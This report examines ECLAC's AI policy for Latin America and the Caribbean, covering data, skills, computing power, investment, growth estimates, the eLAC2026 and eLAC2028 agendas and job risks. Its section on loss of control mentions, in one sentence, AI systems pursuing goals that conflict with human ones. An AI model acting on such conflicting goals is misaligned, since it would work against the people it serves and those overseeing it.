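AI developers need data they can find, read and legally use. The index scores countries separately on the availability of data, the capacity to manage it and the rules that govern it. ILIA's *Enabling Factors* reports that the average data score rose from 35.7 in 2024 to 47.73 in 2025, mainly because scores for capacity and governance improved. Ecuador gained 30 points on capacity and Guatemala 28 on governance. Availability scores stalled in many countries, and 15 of the 19 were below 50.

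The regional average for availability was 37.3. The data score is a simple average of the three parts, so the other two must have averaged about 53. A ministry can adopt a data policy and train staff fairly quickly, but to publish usable data it has to clean old records, agree on formats with other offices and keep the data up to date. Part of the rise in the average may come from changes to the index.

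Copyright is another obstacle. Many countries have no specific rules on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large numbers of documents, so a developer who trains a model on local material risks a lawsuit. The makers of Latam-GPT, an open language model built in the region, avoided this risk by signing agreements with the owners of the data. TeleSemana reports that the agreements gave the project access but limited its scale.

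### Talent, computing power and investment

AI training is expanding. In 2025, 17 of the 19 countries offered master's degrees in AI and eight offered doctorates. By 2026, all 20 offered master's degrees and 14 offered doctorates, while the number teaching AI in schools had risen from six to 11. Research remains concentrated. Soto, Durán and colleagues (2025) report in *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* that Brazil and Mexico have 68% of the region's active AI researchers. The region's gap with the rest of the world in AI skills has widened since 2022, and specialists are leaving faster.

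Soto and colleagues also write that rates of AI literacy are double those of professional training and four times those of specialised talent. They seem to misread their own index. The regional averages of 60.61, 30.28 and 13.32 are scores built from different sub-indicators, so they do not mean that twice as many people are literate in AI as have professional training.

Computing power is even more concentrated than research. In 2025, Brazil had more than 121,000 teraflops of high-performance computing, a measure of calculations per second, while Argentina had 8,582 and Mexico 7,235. ILIA puts Brazil's share at over 90%, though these three figures alone imply slightly less. Relative to population, Uruguay, Costa Rica and Colombia do better on the graphics chips used for AI. Raúl Katz, a telecommunications economist, said at the 2026 launch that the region had enough infrastructure to run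 the AI it was likely to use around the end of the decade. Running a finished model takes far less capacity than training a large one, so a country can have enough computing power to use AI but not to build its own.

The region produces 6.6% of global output but receives 1.12% of the world's investment in AI, about a sixth of what would be proportionate to its economy. In the foreword to the same 2025 summary, ECLAC's Executive Secretary cites an ECLAC study that puts the shortfall at fourfold. Different data or years may explain the difference. Companies have announced more than $8 billion for data centres in the region over ten years, and governments have invested nearly $200 million. The private figure covers announced projects, and companies often delay or cancel projects of this kind.

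### What AI might add to growth

ECLAC expects AI to help the region out of its development traps, but only if governments also support the industries that would use it. 24 Horas reports that the aim at the December 2026 ministerial conference was for the region to move from only using AI to keeping some of the value it creates. ABC Color's *Cepal dice que la región debe "avanzar en apropiación" de la IA* (2026) reports that ECLAC gave the same message when the index was launched that October.

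*Impacto económico de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (Jung and Katz, 2026) is the main attempt to estimate the size of the effect. ECLAC published it as a Project Document, so its conclusions are the authors' own. Katz also co-wrote the 5G estimates that ECLAC used in 2021. Jung and Katz built a model in which AI makes skilled workers more productive and the gain depends on how those workers combine with the economy's other resources. They estimated the model with international data and analyzed the region separately. They identified low investment in AI and a shortage of trained people as the main obstacles.

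A simple textbook equation shows why both obstacles matter:

Output = A × K^a × (q × S)^b × U^c

Here K is capital, S is skilled labour and U is other labour. A stands for general efficiency, and q is the productivity of each skilled worker, which AI raises. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. If AI raises q by 10% and b, the exponent on skilled labour, is 0.3, output is multiplied by 1.1^0.3, an increase of about 2.9%. In an economy that relies less on skilled work, with b at 0.15, the same technology raises output by only 1.4%. These numbers are illustrative and are not Jung and Katz's estimates. AI also raises q less in a country that invests little, so a country short of both money and skills gains less for both reasons.

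Separating cause from effect is difficult in any model of this kind. Countries that are growing quickly have more money to spend on AI, so investment and growth would rise together even if AI contributed nothing. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but rarely remove it. Estimates from past data also reflect the AI systems of those years, which were much weaker than today's. Relationships found mostly in rich countries may not hold in a region where almost half of workers have informal jobs. A national total also doesn't show how the gains are distributed. If large companies adopt AI four times as often as small ones, as the 2026 index suggests, AI could both raise output and widen the productivity gap between them.

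Forecasts by other bodies vary widely. ABC Color's *Países latinoamericanos de la OCDE pueden aumentar su productividad* (2026) reports that the secretary-general of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said in September 2026 that AI could raise labour productivity in its Latin American members by 13% to 53% over the next decade. That is 1.2% to 4.3% a year. The region's economies grew by about 1% a year between 2015 and 2024, so even the low estimate would more than double their growth if employment kept rising at the same pace.

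## What does ECLAC want governments to do about AI, and which risks does it see?

ECLAC wants governments to bring AI into companies, schools and public offices faster, and to provide the necessary skills, connectivity and computing power. In 2026 it put more emphasis on the region earning money from AI as well as paying for it. The risks it discusses most are disruption to jobs, wider inequality, violations of rights by public bodies and dependence on foreign companies.

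ECLAC makes its main case for adopting AI in *Overcoming Development Traps in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025), the position document it presented to ministers in Santiago in November 2024. Three of the four chapters each cover one development trap, and the last covers national policies.

### How AI might ease each trap

ECLAC expects companies to gain from AI through new products, better-targeted marketing and lower running costs. It forecast that AI would contribute $565 billion to the region's output between 2024 and 2030, or about 1% of the total. That is roughly $81 billion a year, not much more than the $71 billion ECLAC attributed to AI for 2023 in an optimistic scenario. About 83% of the 2023 figure consists of spillovers estimated with a statistical model.

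ECLAC notes that Internet access varies less between rich and poor than university education does, so online courses and AI that adapts lessons to each student could reach people whom good schools do not. But many people with Internet access cannot do much with it, and AI tutors would mostly help those who can. ECLAC and Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre, developed a measure of "meaningful connectivity" that takes account of cost, devices, and how often and where people go online. In Chile, 95% of households had Internet access in 2023, but only 36% of people had meaningful connectivity. In Brazil, the figures were 84% and 22%.

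ECLAC hopes that AI will help weak institutions shorten waiting times, improve decisions and tailor services, and that better service will restore trust. In a 2023 Latinobarómetro poll, 70% of respondents had little or no trust in their government. But 66% also thought corruption had fallen little or not at all in two years, and faster service does not make officials honest. ECLAC accepts that fixing public administration also takes leadership and organisation, not just technology.

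### What ECLAC asks governments to do

ECLAC found that AI policies in the region cover data and talent but often leave out computing power. It asked governments to develop national strategies for expanding high-performance computing and to make cloud services easier to access. Cloud services let companies and universities rent computers they could not afford to buy.

ECLAC also wants digital plans to follow a country's productive development policies. A government trying to build up fruit exports, for example, would direct its support for sensors and software to that industry first. ECLAC recommends "digital extension" programmes for small companies, in which specialists help owners choose and install technology.

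ECLAC proposes dividing the work within government among three levels. A high-level council sets goals and commits money. A steering authority writes the rules and audits whether ministries follow them. An executive body builds shared services, such as digital identity, which each ministry can use instead of commissioning its own. ECLAC found good data governance in some public organisations but described these as isolated cases.

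Two of the figures ECLAC uses to argue for more investment cannot be right. It puts AI research spending at 2.0% to 2.5% of GDP in the United States and China, but China spends only about 2.6% of GDP on all research. It also reports $2.8 trillion of funding for the region's AI companies, including $1.9 trillion in Brazil, which is nearly as much as Brazil's annual output. ECLAC probably confused the units. The region does lag on other measures. Between 2010 and 2023 it had 1.2 AI patents per million people, compared with 60.4 in the United States.

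### Choosing which parts of AI to supply

In São Paulo in December 2026, ECLAC shifted its focus from AI adoption to "value appropriation", meaning that the region keeps part of the income and capability that AI creates. This is the subject of *De conectar a transformar* ("From connecting to transforming"), one of the five documents it presented there. In an interview carried by 24 Horas, ECLAC's Marco Llinás argued that the region doesn't need to be in every link of the AI supply chain, which runs from chips and data centres to models and finished applications, and should pick the links where it has the greatest advantages.

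Llinás thinks the region could become a power in applications that raise productivity, for instance in farming. This is a sensible place to start, because a useful farm application depends on knowledge of local soils, crops and buyers, and a developer can build it on someone else's AI model. The companies that would build these applications are mostly small. Of the 2,277 AI companies ECLAC counted in the region in September 2024, 78% had fewer than 50 employees and only 16 had more than 1,000. More than half of the 2,277 were in Brazil.

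Data centres are another candidate, since parts of the region have cheap, clean energy. Llinás wants countries to have some room to manage the data that the centres hold, rather than provide only the land. A government could, for example, offer a tax break only to operators that reserve capacity for local universities or accept local rules on public data. But neighbouring countries compete for the same investment, and an operator can choose whichever has the least demanding conditions. These conditions would work better if several countries set them together.

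Llinás defines digital sovereignty as a greater capacity to decide. He says countries should know what they are buying and be able to avoid depending on a single AI provider, so he recommends having several technology partners. If a tax office can move its records and software from one provider to another, the first has less power to raise prices or withdraw the service. But to be able to switch, the office must keep its data in portable formats and employ people who understand more than one system, which is hard for a small Caribbean state. All the suppliers may also be foreign, so this policy reduces dependence on any one company more than it reduces dependence on foreign technology.

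ECLAC also proposes sharing computing power. Its report for the São Paulo conference covers the state of high-performance computing in the region and opportunities for cooperation. According to 24 Horas, Llinás wants joint projects to build computing networks, which he considers the part of the value chain that generates the most income. Sharing makes economic sense because a large computer costs much the same whether it is busy or idle, and few countries could keep one busy alone. However, most of the region's capacity is in Brazil, so partners would need firm rules on who gets time on the machines. A network for researchers would also bring in little of the income Llinás mentioned, because most of it goes to companies that sell computing.

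ECLAC said after the conference that Latin America is missing its chance to use AI to escape the low-productivity trap, according to Jornal de Brasília's *América Latina perde a chance de usar IA* (2026). The article also mentions plans to produce semiconductors in Mexico, an industry much more expensive to enter than farm software.

### From eLAC2026 to eLAC2028

The agendas that governments adopted at the two conferences, neither of which is binding, show a similar shift.

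| | eLAC2026 | eLAC2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Santiago, 8 November 2024 | São Paulo, 2 December 2026 |
| Title | Digital agenda | Digital and artificial intelligence agenda |
| Objectives | 38 | 36 |
| Place of AI | One of six groups of objectives, shared with innovation and other new technologies | Building the capacity for AI infrastructure and handling the economic and social changes AI brings |
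| Digital sovereignty | A phrase in one objective, on computing capacity | A regional priority |

TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028 con la soberanía digital* (2026) describes sovereignty as a priority of the new agenda. The earlier agenda, eLAC2026, uses the term only in objective 19, which calls for countries to develop computing capacity "with a view to strengthening digital sovereignty". eLAC2026 was also supposed to begin a shift to practical work. In ECLAC's *eLAC Begins a New Stage Centered on Concrete Actions and Projects* (2024), Llinás promised a stage that would prioritize "action and concrete projects".

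Press accounts of eLAC2028 describe its aims more than the wording of its objectives. The text of eLAC2026, which ECLAC printed in full in its conference report, sets out what governments had already accepted on AI governance and data:

- Objective 6 calls for stronger protection of personal data, with clear steps for compliance.
- Objective 10 calls for ethical and responsible frameworks for AI, including guidelines and regulations that protect rights, privacy and transparency and reduce bias.
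- Objective 13 calls for international collaboration on AI, including on talent, data and infrastructure.
- Objective 15 encourages countries to share software, AI models and data based on open standards.
- Objective 21 supports regional digital and data markets, with fewer administrative barriers and more compatible rules.
- Objective 37 asks for data governance within the state, so that public offices can exchange information securely and use it in decisions.

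Objective 10 comes closest to a position on AI law. It calls for regulation that is flexible enough to keep up with the technology. None of the 38 objectives calls for a risk-based law, which would put stricter duties on more dangerous uses of AI, or for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Governments could go further at home, and ECLAC listed AI bills before the legislatures of ten countries.

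### The risks that ECLAC names

ECLAC's officials rarely present AI as purely beneficial. Panamá América's *Aprueban agenda digital latinoamericana para desarrollar y aprovechar la IA* reports that when Llinás introduced the position document in Santiago, he said that countries must adopt AI ethically and strategically and that its challenges need a collective response.

| Risk | What ECLAC or eLAC2026 proposes |
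|---|---|
| Workers lose tasks or jobs to automation | Retraining and support for new sectors |
| AI benefits a small elite and widens existing gaps | Better connections, digital skills and AI adapted to local needs |
| Public bodies use AI in ways that discriminate or deny due process | Ethical frameworks, transparency and data protection |
| Disinformation and extremist content spread | Media education and mechanisms against false, harmful and illegal content |
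| A few companies dominate digital and data markets | Rules against monopolistic practices |
| Countries depend on foreign providers | Several suppliers, local applications and shared computing |

There are more figures on the risk to jobs than on any other risk. Researchers led by the economist Raúl Katz rated how easily AI could automate the tasks in each occupation, allowing for things that machines found hard, such as handling objects, creative work and dealing with people. They applied the ratings to the mix of occupations in seven countries. The first column below covers machine learning used for prediction and classification, and the second adds generative AI.

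| Country | Jobs affected by machine learning, 2023 | With generative AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 34.1% | 49.9% |
| Costa Rica | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Chile | 37.3% | 46.7% |
| Brazil | 37.1% | 43.8% |
| Argentina | 34.4% | 43.3% |
| Mexico | 35.0% | 40.9% |
| Ecuador | 30.2% | 33.9% |

These estimates are not forecasts of unemployment, because ECLAC assumes that every company adopts the technology fully, which is far from the case, and an "affected" worker may keep the job and do it differently. They also rest on a judgement of what AI could do in about 2023, and today's systems can do much more. The differences between groups of workers may be more useful than the totals. Machine learning threatens jobs that need only basic education almost twice as much as those that need higher education, while generative AI affects professional work much more than machine learning does. Workers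 with a mid-level education are generally the most exposed to either technology. ECLAC warns that people may lose work faster than new jobs appear, so retraining that begins after the layoffs will come late.

ECLAC warns that government use of AI could violate equality before the law, due process, privacy and access to information. Citizens can contest an automated decision only if they know that a computer was used to make it. ECLAC found public registers of government AI systems only in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay. Transparency Brazil, a civil society group, compiled the Brazilian register, and Adolfo Ibáñez University compiled the Chilean one. Colombia's presidency discontinued its dashboard in 2023. A legal requirement to register government AI systems would be a modest first step towards the transparency called for in eLAC2026.

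### Loss of control and the most advanced models

None of eLAC2026's 38 objectives concerns people losing control of AI systems, the use of AI to cause mass casualties, or the safety of the most capable ("frontier") models. The closest is objective 10, which mentions "ensuring model security". The agenda's original text is in Spanish, and *seguridad* means both safety and security, so the phrase could refer to how a model behaves or to protecting it from hackers.

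The position document's introduction and its chapters on growth and inequality do not discuss these dangers either. A footnote in the chapter on institutions refers readers to MIT's AI Risk Repository, which had documented more than 700 risks. These include AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, but the risks ECLAC names beside the footnote concern quality standards, misuse and rights. ECLAC also cites *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and others, which is largely about how governments could use control of AI chips to manage dangerous systems. ECLAC uses the paper only for information on what computing power AI requires and who has access to it.

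A text on ECLAC's website comes closer to discussing catastrophic misuse when it warns of "new AI-enabled digital weapons". It connects these weapons with two harms, misinformation and surveillance. It also mentions loss of cultural diversity and threats to human rights and democracy.

ECLAC's priorities are understandable, since the region produced one advanced model in 2023 and the United States produced 61. Its governments cannot inspect a model that a company trains in California. But a dangerous system built abroad can still harm a country, for example if criminals use it to attack hospitals or the power grid. Objective 4 of eLAC2026, on protecting critical infrastructure from digital threats, covers part of this risk. The region would influence the models themselves mainly through diplomacy. At the Santiago conference, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill,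 said that all countries must take part in decisions on how to manage AI. Llinás wants Latin America to take a common position in such talks despite its ideological differences.

### Is adoption the right place to start?

ECLAC often presents slow adoption as the greater danger. It titled its announcement of a March 2025 conference *Artificial Intelligence Is Changing the World, and Latin America and the Caribbean Cannot Fall Behind*, although the programme also included a manual of good practices from a network on democracy and AI. By contrast, a session on "local and contextual" AI at LACIGF, the regional Internet governance forum for civil society groups, companies and governments, started from what each country already had. The organisers asked how to strengthen local creativity and economies, and left policy frameworks for the second half of the session.

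Adoption is easy to count but can still achieve little. In a 2023 survey of almost 1,800 manufacturing executives that ECLAC cites, 68% said their companies had started to use AI, but only 16% had met their goals for it. ECLAC also draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology has often enriched a few people until others gained the power to claim a share. ECLAC says governments must adapt AI to local conditions and train workers, and eLAC2026 calls for local solutions. These proposals address much of these concerns in principle, but retraining does not give workers more say over how employers use AI, which is what Acemoglu and Johnson stress.

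Digital sovereignty is hard to achieve at the region's scale. ECLAC estimates that the region accounted for only 3.7% of world spending on AI in 2023, so its governments would have limited power over suppliers even if they acted together, and they mostly buy separately. Llinás's definition of digital sovereignty partly avoids this problem, since a country can compare offers and keep its data portable without building its own model. Joint purchasing would add some bargaining power, though nine of the region's 33 countries were not among those that approved eLAC2028.

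Businesses commonly object that early regulation deters investment, because companies will not build where they cannot predict the rules. ECLAC's text of eLAC2026 partly accommodates this concern. Objective 9 calls for a legal environment that encourages competition, investment and innovation, and objective 10 combines safeguards with flexibility. ECLAC adds that good rules can help adoption by giving users and companies reasons to trust the technology. But flexible rules may not reassure investors if officials can change them at short notice. Compatible rules across the region, which objective 21 supports, could matter as much to investors as light regulation.
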